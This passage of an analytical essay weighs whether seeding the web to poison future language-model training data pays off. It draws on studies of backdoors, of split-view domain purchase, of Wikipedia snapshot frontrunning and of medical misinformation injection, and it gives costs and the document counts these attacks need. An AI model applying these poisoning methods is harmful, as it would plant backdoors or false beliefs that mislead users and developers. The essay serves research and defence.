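# The economics of seeding the web to poison future AI training data

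## How web text becomes training data, and what a speculative poisoner bets on

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next word in a pretraining corpus, an enormous collection of text that other people have mostly put on the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. Almost anyone can publish a web page and so try to get a sentence into the corpus, and a few people try this to change what the model later does.

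The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data, either by inserting samples or by modifying them. In speculative poisoning, the adversary does not have that control yet. They publish content meant to alter future models without knowing which developers will train on it, if any, or when. Seeding means placing such content on web pages, whether the attacker's own or other people's. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies such an attacker. The attacker can use the web like anyone else and run the filtering tools that some developers publish, but has no access to anyone's training code, data or model, and cannot choose which pages a crawler visits.

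An insider has an easier job. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often gather post-training data from outside contractors and that an adversary could infiltrate that workforce, though it adds that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. An outsider's job is also easier if the dataset is already known. Some image datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that anyone who bought a lapsed domain on such a list could serve new content to every later user. It also showed that Wikipedia's snapshots ran on a predictable schedule, so a malicious edit could enter the snapshot before an editor reverted it. The maintainers of six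 of the ten datasets it examined then adopted the integrity checks it recommended. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues wanted attacks that work "without guessing beforehand which parts of the web will be collected", whereas a speculative poisoner has to make that guess.

Much poisoning research also assumes that the attacker's text will reach the training data. Souly and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can already alter a fixed number of training examples, and ask how many an attack requires. They found that about 250 documents were enough for a simple attack on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, which develops Claude and took part in the experiment, commented that the attacker's main constraint had always been getting any documents into the training data, rather than the number of documents.

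Speculative poisoning also differs from tampering with live retrieval, in which an AI system fetches current web pages while it answers. A page used this way can affect answers as soon as the system fetches it, but stops doing so when the page disappears. Marketers who practise generative engine optimisation (GEO), publishing content designed for AI answers to cite or repeat, can profit from live retrieval even if no model ever learns from their pages.

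### From web page to released model

First, a crawler, a program that automatically fetches and stores web pages, has to reach the page. Some developers run their own crawlers, but many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases regular snapshots of crawled pages. The archive holds raw page code, so the corpus builder next runs an extraction tool, which tries to keep the main text and drop the menus, footers and advertisements. The builder then filters and deduplicates the text, in an order that varies by developer. These three steps make up curation.

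*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports document counts for one such corpus, which the team built at the Chinese company Meituan from Common Crawl snapshots. They began with 184.9 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced that to 39.1 billion. Rules about surface features, such as length and the proportion of symbols, left 34.2 billion. A small model then scored every page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and the team dropped any page that fell short on any of the four. That left 23.2 billion, about one in eight of the original documents, though nearly nine in ten of those removed by then were exact copies. The team next removed pages with overlapping wording, then pages with nearly the same meaning. Finally, they sampled from the remaining pages, favoring those with higher scores.

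None of these steps looks for deliberate poisoning. Filters of this kind work on whole documents, as Graf and colleagues note, and do not separate a page's own text from text added by visitors. Apart from the blocklist, provenance (a record of where a piece of data came from, who wrote it and whether it has changed) plays little part, so whether a page is kept depends mostly on how its text looks.

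*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced a page from a web crawl into a training corpus. The paper studied tools released by opponents of AI, including Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. Common Crawl had captured some of these pages in early 2025, 36 of them in the two crawls the team examined. The team searched the parts of FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, that came from those two crawls, and found one maze page among more than 443 million documents. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. The text was statistical babble, but FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. The other 35 pages had dropped out between the crawls and FineWeb.

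A document in the corpus still has to change the model, and the change has to last. During pretraining, the page is one of billions that shape the model. Post-training then uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, such as example answers and human ratings of replies. Graf and colleagues saw a planted preference fade during this stage. If the effect lasts until release, it can spread to many products, because other companies build on the released model.

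Several parties control these steps, and the attacker holds little of that control.

| Step | Who decides | How a seeded page or its effect can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The site's owner; the attacker only on their own site | A spam check blocks the text, or a moderator deletes it |
| Crawling | Common Crawl or the developer; site owners can turn crawlers away | No crawler visits while the text is up |
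| Text extraction | The corpus builder | The tool treats the text as page furniture |
| Filtering | The corpus builder | The page fails a rule or scores too low |
| Deduplication | The corpus builder | The page resembles another one too closely |
| Sampling | The developer | The final mix leaves the page out |
| Pretraining | The developer | Too few seeded documents are present to matter |
| Post-training | The developer, and later any firm that adapts the model | Further training weakens or removes the effect |
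| Release | The developer | Tests expose the problem, or the model never ships |

### What the attacker may want

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Ordinary testing can miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. A backdoor is valuable only to an attacker who can later put the trigger in the model's input or arrange for others to do so.

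Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim or a brand on ordinary questions, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested it with pairs of rival companies, measuring how often a model preferred the company that the planted text had praised. The manipulation can affect any user who asks a relevant question, but testers can encounter it the same way.

A poisoner who wants to damage a model's general quality needs neither a trigger nor a message. A service called Poison Fountain feeds crawlers text and code that read normally but contain errors. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples by hand and found at least one defect in 68 per cent of them. People who use the service hope to make models worse, or at least to make developers spend more on cleaning data.

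### The bet as a formula

An attacker deciding whether to seed faces an ordinary investment problem: costs now, and an uncertain return later.

**Expected profit = P(N ≥ n) × q × V × d − (F + m × c)**

- *m* is the number of placements the attacker attempts.
- *p* is the inclusion probability, the chance that one attempted placement ends up in the final corpus.
- *N* is the number of placements that do end up there. On average it equals m × p.
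- *n* is the number of documents the attack needs in the corpus in order to work.
- *P(N ≥ n)* is the chance that at least n get in.
- *q* is the chance that the effect survives to release, given that at least n got in.
- *V* is the payoff from a released model that carries the effect.
- *d* is the discount for delay, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the wait grows.
- *F* is the fixed cost of preparing the campaign.
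- *c* is the cost of one placement.

Graf and colleagues calculate the inclusion probability by multiplying three chances: that a page accepts the text, that the text comes through crawling and extraction, and that the filters keep it. For comments on other people's pages, they get a little over one in a thousand. Both p and c depend on what counts as an attempt. They are lower if the attacker counts every page tried, including those with nowhere to post, than if the attacker counts only pages where the text went up. Either count works as long as p and c use the same one.

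For someone who seeds the web out of opposition to AI rather than for profit, V is whatever they would have paid for the result. The hard threshold n is a simplification that fits a backdoor better than belief manipulation, where a little more text presumably moves the model a little further. The discount is easy to underestimate. *CuraWeb* dates from July 2026, but its snapshots run only from 2013 to 2024, so any model trained on it learns from pages already at least a year and a half old.

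This toy example uses invented, round numbers, not estimates of a real campaign. The attacker needs n = 100 documents, and each placement has p = 0.01. Preparation costs F = $5,000, and each placement costs c = $0.50. A working poison would be worth V = $200,000, with q = 0.1 and, because the payoff comes late, d = 0.8. Once the count reaches 100, the bet is worth 0.1 × $200,000 × 0.8 = $16,000.

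An attacker who buys n/p placements, which is 10,000 here, loses money on average. Graf and colleagues use the same ratio to estimate the volume an attack requires, but it yields the necessary 100 inclusions only on average. The probability of getting at least that many, P(N ≥ n), is about 51 per cent. The expected return is therefore $8,160 and the costs are $10,000, for an expected loss of $1,840.

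Another 2,000 placements cost $1,000. They raise the average count to 120 and the chance of reaching 100 to about 97 per cent. The expected return is now $15,520 against costs of $11,000, a profit of $4,520. But if q is 5 per cent instead of 10, the campaign loses $3,240 on average, and the attacker has no good way to check q in advance.

### Independent and shared failures

The extra 2,000 placements were an inexpensive safety margin. They were enough because the example assumed that each page succeeds or fails independently of the rest. Under that assumption, the number of inclusions typically differs from its average by about the square root of the average. An attacker who needs 250 inclusions and expects about 277 has a 95 per cent chance of getting enough, since the square root of 277 is about 17 and the 27 spare inclusions are about 1.6 times that. The safety margin is 11 per cent more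 volume. For a target of 1,000, it would be only about 5 per cent.

Pages in a real pipeline do not fail independently. One new filter, or one crawl that the developer skips, can remove all of them together. Call the chance of such an event s, and let p now stand for the inclusion probability when the event does not happen. Then:

**P(N ≥ n) = (1 − s) × P(N ≥ n, if no shared failure occurs)**

However large m becomes, the result never exceeds 1 − s. If s is 40 per cent in the toy example, the 12,000 placements now reach the target 58 per cent of the time and the campaign loses about $1,700. Doubling the placements to 24,000 raises the chance to its limit of 60 per cent, but it also raises the costs to $17,000 and the loss to $7,400. The extra placements don't protect the attacker against a single decision that catches them all. Making the placements different enough from one another could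 help, but each would presumably cost more than a repeated one.

Nobody outside the developers can say how large s is in practice, but several findings suggest that it is not small. Li and colleagues ran two sets of rules over the same 39.1 billion documents. Their relaxed version kept 34.2 billion and the traditional thresholds kept 12.7 billion, so the choice of thresholds determined whether more than 21 billion documents were kept. They also found families of pages built on a single template, some with hundreds of thousands of members, which ordinary duplicate detection had missed, and they treated the pages in each family as redundant together. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a single rule accounted for most of the removals of Poison Fountain's prose. That rule had nothing to do with the planted errors, and it removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. Timing can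 also exclude many pages at once, since no page first published in 2025 could have entered *CuraWeb*, regardless of how many were published.

An attacker who does not care which model they alter can spread the risk across developers, but only to the extent that the developers differ. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on building training corpora, describes the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines as "largely homogeneous", and says most rely on the same general kinds of rules. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that between almost none and about half of Poison Fountain prose survived, depending on the pipeline. Both can be true if developers use similar steps with different settings. In that case, a second developer gives the attacker another chance, but not a fully independent one. A page that Common Crawl never captured is also unavailable to every developer who relies on its crawls.

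Shared failure hurts attackers who have already bought enough volume, but it can help those who have not. Imagine 1,000 placements, an average inclusion probability of 5 per cent and a target of 250 (invented figures again). If the pages succeed independently, about 50 get in, give or take 7, and the attack has practically no chance. Suppose instead that the pipeline rejects everything nine times in ten and admits half the pages one time in ten. The average is still 5 per cent, but the attacker now reaches 250 about one time in ten. To work out P(N ≥ n), the attacker therefore needs to know both the average inclusion rate and how strongly the placements tend to succeed or fail together.

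## The case that seeding is cheap and favours the attacker

People who think seeding favours the attacker argue that writing a web page and keeping it online costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of a large payoff can justify the expense. If the campaign fails, the attacker loses only that outlay. Each new crawl gives pages that are still online another chance to enter training data, and an attacker who fails with nine developers still succeeds if the tenth trains on enough of the text.

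The developer has to screen every document. *CuraWeb*, the Meituan corpus, still held 23.2 billion documents after quality scoring. If 250 of them were poisoned, a detector that caught 99 per cent of poison but wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 23 million clean ones. That is too many to read, but the developer could drop them all and lose only a thousandth of the corpus. The harder problem is building a detector that accurate. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partners in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, makes organisations responsible for keeping malicious material out of the data they use. Yet it calls filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and says that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it.

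An attacker needs only one developer to train on the poisoned text, but has to get many pages into that developer's data. Even the simple attack that Souly and colleagues tested took about 250 documents. If ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of training on enough of the text, the attacker would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. If all ten relied on the same crawl and similar filters, that chance could be as low as 5 per cent.

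### Buying part of a known dataset

The best price evidence for this view comes from a paper that Carlini and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at a leading security conference in 2024. Their first attack is to buy lapsed domains whose addresses appear in large image datasets. Maintainers of these datasets publish the addresses of pictures instead of the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million pictures, each with a caption.

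Someone who buys a domain can change the pictures that downloaders receive from it, but can't alter the captions or add addresses to the list. Carlini and colleagues named this attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the downloader see different things at the same address.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates the cost of buying expired domains that appear in ten datasets. The researchers looked up every domain in May and August 2022 and counted one as expired only if every lookup failed. They counted it as buyable only if a registrar offered it for ordinary sale, which excluded domains held by speculators for resale. They used Google Domains' prices from July 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in either LAION-400M (roughly 41,000) or COYO-700M, a similar dataset (roughly 75,000), at less than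 a fifth of a cent per image.

With $1,000, the minimum share ranged from 0.01 to 0.61 per cent, depending on the dataset. This table shows the share for five datasets and the number of pictures it represents.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Minimum share for $1,000 | Pictures in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
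| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

The calculation assumes that the attacker buys the best-value domains first, so each further dollar buys fewer pictures. In LAION-400M, on these minimum figures, spending nearly seventeen times as much buys about five times as many pictures. Older datasets tend to have more lapsed domains, but a new one can be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, 30 August 2022, and found that $1,000 would have bought 0.1 per cent of it. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, long enough for some of the domains collected early on to expire.

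Buying a dataset's expired domains only helps an attacker if people still download the dataset. To check, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged incoming requests, returning only an error message. They counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's addresses on the domains they controlled, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to those domains. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, including at least ten a month for LAION-400M.

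They also tested whether replacing such a small share of the data could change a model. On their own machines, they replaced LAION-400M pictures from domains that $1,000 could have bought, then trained a model that matches pictures to text. They replaced 1,000 pictures for each target, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The model gave the chosen wrong label to six of the ten target pictures. In a second test, a safety filter misjudged about nine of ten harmless target pictures as unsafe. These samples are small, but $1,000 was clearly enough to affect a model of this kind.

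### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The second attack, on Wikipedia's snapshots, doesn't require buying anything. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. An attacker can instead make the edit just before a snapshot, so that it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning.

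In 2022, Wikipedia took a snapshot of its English articles twice a month, copying them in a regular order over nearly a day. Researchers could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. In 18 months of edit history, they found that about 32 per cent of reversions came more than an hour after the bad edit. Combining these findings, they estimated that an attacker who tried once on every article would get the edit into the snapshot for 6.5 per cent of them. They ran the same analysis on 35 other language editions and found 22 easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2.

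Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, so 6.5 per cent is a calculation from past behaviour. The calculation uses conservative assumptions about timing but does not account for Wikipedia's other defences. They expected limits on editing speed and bans on abusive IP addresses to stop anyone from altering that much of the encyclopedia. The figure makes more sense as the success rate of a single edit than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could corrupt.

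Wikipedia is also a much smaller part of training data than it used to be. It supplied over three-quarters of the words used to train the 2018 language model BERT, and 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a later public corpus. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 per cent of the documents in a recent corpus, and argue that this limits what frontrunning can show about the web at large. At that share, even a 6.5 per cent success rate would affect only about 44 documents per million. In a corpus of a billion documents, though, that is about 44,000, more than enough if an attack needs hundreds of documents rather than a fixed share of the total.

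### What has changed since

Both sets of measurements are old. The count of expired domains dates from August 2022 and the prices from July 2023. When the NSA and its partners warned in May 2025 that poisoning could cost as little as $60, they were repeating Carlini and colleagues' figures.

Six of the datasets adopted integrity checks based on fingerprints of the original pictures. The most widely used download tool can verify these fingerprints, but the check is optional. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no such fingerprints. For each of them, Carlini and colleagues found that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.01 or 0.02 per cent of its data.

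The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has been moving the site's snapshots to a new system for other reasons. In October 2025 its engineers were testing the new exports and prepared a notice to retire the old ones, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. *Wikimedia Downloads* now sends users to the new files and describes the snapshots as monthly. The 2022 timings are therefore probably out of date, but an attacker may still be able to time a bad edit so that a snapshot captures it before editors remove it, since the new schedule could be as predictable as the old one.

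### Medical misinformation for five dollars

An experiment in medicine also suggests that poisoning is cheap. Alber, Oermann and colleagues at New York University published it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, using the Pile as their training data. They chose 20 topics in each of three areas: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The technology news site TechSpot reported that these topics appeared in about 4.5 per cent of the Pile's documents. The team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write false medical articles, and replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the material on one area with these. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to repeat misinformation about that area, and also produced more harmful content about medical subjects that the false articles had not covered.

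When the team then reduced the false text to only 0.001 per cent of the training data, more than 7 per cent of the model's answers contained incorrect information, TechSpot reported. A model trained on clean data also makes mistakes, so the poison accounts for only part of that figure.

Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the team's result for vaccine misinformation. The team replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, with 2,000 false articles that cost $5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent. It is unclear from the quotation whether this was a relative rise, which would be slight, or a rise of 4.8 percentage points.

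The team also estimated the cost of poisoning a larger model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens. An attacker would need 40,000 articles to make up the same 0.001 per cent of the training data, at an estimated cost of less than $100. This assumes that the number of poisoned articles has to grow with the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that it did not for their backdoor, and if the same held for misinformation, poisoning the larger model would still cost about $5.

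The experiment also supports the claim that the developer would struggle to notice. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five of the team's medical benchmarks. According to TechSpot, neither further training on instructions nor careful prompting removed the problem. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships worked better. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reports that this check caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content in a simulation.

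But the $5 covered only the writing. The researchers put the articles directly into the corpus, so every one was included. An outsider whose pages had a 1 per cent chance of inclusion would need about four million articles to get 40,000 in. The text would cost about $10,000, which a determined company or government could easily afford. The attacker would also have to publish the pages where crawlers would find them and make them different enough to survive deduplication, and the team's estimate doesn't include that work.

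### The price of an account

Some attackers would rather post on other people's sites than run their own. Many of those sites require an account, and opening one often requires a code sent to a phone. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these codes in bulk. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge track the daily price of the codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, and described their index in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025).

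*Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the index, gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A code cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification. Worldwide, codes for Meta's sites averaged $0.08, while those for WhatsApp, which Meta owns but the index lists separately, averaged $1.02.

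When the researchers used these codes to try to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21 per cent of the time, and codes from another worked more than 90 per cent of the time. At the average US price, and assuming no refunds, each working account would cost about $1.24 with the first vendor and $0.29 with the second. Even the higher price is small if the account can post many times before a moderator removes it.

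Ready-made comments are also cheap. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study, co-written by Dek, which found that about ten euros would buy 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or five cents each. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempted comment on an ordinary web page has a 0.15 per cent chance of entering a corpus. If these comments cost the same as those on social media, an attacker would need about 167,000 attempts to get 250 into a corpus on average, at a cost of up to roughly €8,300. The true cost could be lower, because a seller might charge only for comments that appear, whereas the estimate also counts pages that refuse them. It could also be higher, because the seller's price is for social media, where posting many comments in one place is easy. Either way, the cost is in the thousands, which is more than the $5 or $60 people usually quote but still low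 by the standards of advertising or espionage.

### Uncertainty on both sides

In ordinary seeding, the attacker doesn't know whether a page will enter a corpus, and the developer doesn't know whether the corpus contains poison. Carlini and colleagues' attacks remove most of the attacker's uncertainty. When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the attacker can see every address in advance, people are already downloading from them, and anyone who buys one of the domains can watch the requests arrive. For Wikipedia, the attacker knows that developers use the snapshots and roughly when the next one will copy an article. The attacker still doesn't know who is downloading the data or what they will train with it, but these attacks are much less speculative than putting up a page and waiting, and their prices reflect that.

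The same arrangement also helps the defender. The maintainer of an image list once held the original picture, so a later user can check whether the new download matches it. Wikipedia's editors eventually spot most vandalism, so it can delay a snapshot until they have. But datasets of ordinary crawled pages, as NSA and its partners point out, have no trusted curator and no original version to check against. Maintainers can therefore most easily stop the attacks whose prices are known to be low. Seeding ordinary pages is harder to stop, but nobody has measured its price nearly as well.

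The paper's conference reviewers raised a related objection, that the attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing and so revealed no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and that attacks on computer systems often succeed because people fail to use a known defence. Their reply is convincing for image lists but doesn't apply to crawled text. Common Crawl stores the page itself, so a later buyer of the domain can't change the archived copy.

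Supporters of this view need to show what ordinary seeding costs for each document that reaches a corpus, rather than for each document written. They also need to show that the effect lasts until release and that somebody would gain enough from it to repay even a small investment. The low price of text doesn't establish any of this, but it does reduce the return a campaign needs to be worthwhile. A campaign that costs $8,000 and is worth $1 million when it works breaks even at a success rate of less than 1 per cent.

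Carlini and colleagues also looked for earlier uses of the domain attack by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. They found one case in the smaller dataset, a speculator showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. In slides for a talk on the work, they noted that there were almost no real attacks on machine learning systems, despite about 6,000 papers on the subject. They suggested that researchers had studied the damage an attack could do and neglected whether anyone could carry it out. But the domain attack had been available for years, at a price almost anyone could pay. If nobody used it, the most likely explanations are that few people had thought of it or that few saw any profit in it, and only the first would support the theory that seeding favours the attacker.

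## The case that seeding mostly fails to pay: lessons from web and email spam

Sceptics accept that seeding is possible but argue that it is usually a bad investment. They say this explains why Carlini and colleagues found thousands of papers on attacking machine learning but almost no real attacks. An unscrupulous person with $10,000 could spend it on email fraud or stolen passwords instead, so seeding would have to be more profitable than those alternatives to attract them.

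Around 2010, computer crime researchers faced a similar puzzle. Nearly two billion people used the internet and many ignored basic security advice, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Some explained this with economic theory, and others measured what spammers earned. Spam is a useful precedent for seeding because spammers also produce huge amounts of unwanted text and hope that a little gets past the filters. But spam made money, so the sceptics' case depends on how seeding differs from spam.

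### Why feasible attacks go unused

The common security rule that a system is only as safe as its weakest point holds when one determined attacker targets one person. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) points out that someone who attacks a million people has to spend something on each of them, so the average return matters more than the best case. A thief who guesses bank passwords from the names of people's dogs, for example, may open an occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

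Suppose each name cost $1 to find, and one in 10,000 unlocked an account worth $1,000 to the thief (invented figures). Finding a million names would cost the thief $1 million and yield $100,000. A hundred of those million people would be profitable to rob, but the thief can't tell in advance which ones. Florêncio and Herley conclude that many attacks can't be made profitable even when many profitable targets exist.

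Herley set out the condition for profit more formally in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014). The average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed the average cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. Herley rejects the common assumption that online attacks cost almost nothing, because if spam were free, it would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

A sceptic can argue that if seeding were both free and profitable, training corpora should be full of deliberate poison, and nobody has shown that they are. This argument is weaker for seeding than it was for spam. Anyone with an email account can see spam, but a backdoor might depend on a few hundred pages among billions, and its owner would have good reason to keep it secret.

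### Which parts of seeding scale

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted ones, which take effort for each person. Spam is scalable. Once the infrastructure is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs only negligibly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk.

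If the same budget pays for emailing a million people or researching 100, each researched victim must yield, on average, 10,000 times as much to match the return from mass email. That is possible only when a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough for this (Herley says fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth), but the same concentration means a targeted attacker should ignore almost everyone.

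Seeding scales well in some respects. Text is cheap to write, and one poisoned model can reach all its users at no further cost to the attacker, whereas a spammer has to persuade each customer separately. But placing the text is harder, because many sites require accounts and deduplication removes pages that are too similar.

A backdoor also requires targeted work after it is planted. Its owner has to find a product that runs on the affected model, get the trigger into that product's input, and have something to gain from the result. Herley describes a similar pattern in the Nigerian advance-fee scam, which starts with a mass mailing but then requires someone to manipulate each person who replies. Belief manipulation avoids this work because ordinary users ask the relevant questions themselves.

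Finding good targets can take more effort than attacking them. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley compares the attacker to a detector with too many false alarms, since attacking a victim who yields nothing still takes effort. By Herley's calculation, if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. Learning what that sign is also requires many past victims. The owner of a backdoor would start with no past victims, and companies often don't disclose which model their product uses.

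### What 350 million emails earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known measurement of spam's returns. The team studied Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. Some infected machines relayed those orders to others, so the team ran eight relays and changed the links in the messages that passed through them. People who clicked reached the team's harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The experiment did not add to the spam Storm was already sending.

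One campaign advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days. Another tried to get people to install Storm's malware disguised as software for viewing an electronic postcard.

| Stage | Pharmacy campaign | Rate | Postcard campaign | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347.6 million | – | 83.7 million | – |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 1 in 4 | 21.1 million | 1 in 4 |
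| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 | 3,827 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Purchases attempted or programs run | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million | 316 | 1 in 265,000 |

The team's copy of the pharmacy site showed an error page at checkout, so the team counted attempted purchases as sales. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The team's relays handled only about 1.5 per cent of Storm's network. At the same rate across the full network, the campaign would have earned about $9,500 on each day it was active, or about $3.5 million if it ran every day for a year. The spammer would probably have kept half and the pharmacy business the rest.

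Spammers could also pay someone else to send their messages, at slightly under $80 per million. At that price, the pharmacy emails would have cost more than $25,000 to send, and the spammer's half of the sales would have been less than $1,400. Kanich and colleagues calculated that sending would have had to be about 20 times cheaper to be profitable. They suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, in which case their main cost would have been the labour of perhaps two or three good programmers.

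Sending a spam email at the retail price cost less than a hundredth of a cent, which was still too much for the spam to be profitable. The text of a poisoning campaign may be just as cheap, but that is little evidence of profit without knowing what an average attempt earns. The success rates for spam don't carry over to seeding. Kanich and colleagues called their results a single data point and warned against using the rates in any other context.

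### Who made money from spam

A feud between two Russian pharmacy businesses led to leaks of their internal data, which gave researchers better financial records. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) analysed three programmes with more than $185 million in combined sales: GlavMed, its sister programme SpamIt, and their rival RX-Promotion. The researchers had bought from all three in earlier studies and found all their own orders in the leaked records.

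These programmes ran the shops, took payments and arranged delivery. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, brought in customers for a commission, usually 30 to 40 per cent of each sale. SpamIt's affiliates mostly sent email, while GlavMed's mostly manipulated search results. GlavMed's affiliates are the closest precedent for seeding because they too published web pages for an automated system to collect and rank.

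Search manipulation could pay very well, but most of GlavMed's affiliates earned little. GlavMed took in $81 million between January 2007 and April 2010, compared with SpamIt's $92 million, and the highest-earning affiliate in the records made about $4.6 million from web-based advertising. GlavMed's median affiliate earned only $292 a year, against $3,320 at SpamIt and $428 at RX-Promotion. These commissions don't account for the affiliates' own costs, so many of them probably lost money. Across the three programmes, the top tenth of affiliates brought in 75 to 90 per cent of the revenue.

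Running a programme was more dependable, but the margins were thin. For every $100 that RX-Promotion took between March and September 2010, about $38 went to affiliates, $18 to goods and shipping, $13 to payment processing and $15 to other costs, leaving $16. McCoy and colleagues put the usual profit of a successful programme at 10 to 20 per cent of sales, and thought that even a modest disruption could threaten it.

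### The payment bottleneck

The spam trade was easiest to disrupt through its banks. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and traced those for medicines, software and imitation luxury goods to 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid cards, whose records showed which bank collected the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume.

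Levchenko and colleagues compared ways to interrupt this business by how much a spammer would pay for a replacement and how much revenue they would lose in the meantime. A new web address could cost less than $1, and new servers were also cheap and quick to find. A new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange. Many programmes switched banks in the four months after the study, but losing a bank could still be expensive. RX-Promotion lost card processing for its controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, from May to August 2010, and ran at a loss in at least one of those months.

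A seeding campaign doesn't have this weak point, because usually no customer pays the attacker through a bank. A sceptic would reply that the lack of paying customers is the problem with seeding as a business.

Herley argues that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. Stolen bank passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", and mules were scarcer than passwords. A mule receives the stolen funds and sends them on by an irreversible method. One network of infected computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

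An altered model is also a form of access, and the attacker still needs a way to profit from it. The attacker could sell the service to a company that wants models to praise its brand, but that client would find it hard to verify the results. Pharmacy programmes could trace each sale to an affiliate's link and paid only for results, so they didn't have to judge methods in advance. A model's answer has no such link, so if the model starts to favour a brand, the seeded pages may be responsible or the brand may simply have become more popular. The client can also often get its brand into AI answers sooner through live retrieval.

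Some spam made money without selling anything directly. Kanich and colleagues describe "stock spam", in which spammers promote a rarely traded share they already own and profit when its price rises. A poisoner could try something similar by making models recommend a company's products or shares. But a stock spammer chooses when to send the messages and can watch the price react, while a poisoner doesn't know when, or whether, an affected model will be released.

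### What feedback is worth

Spammers also quickly learned what worked. Storm's machines reported whether each message had been delivered and, if not, why. Most visits to the pharmacy site came within a day of the email, although a tenth came between a week and a month later.

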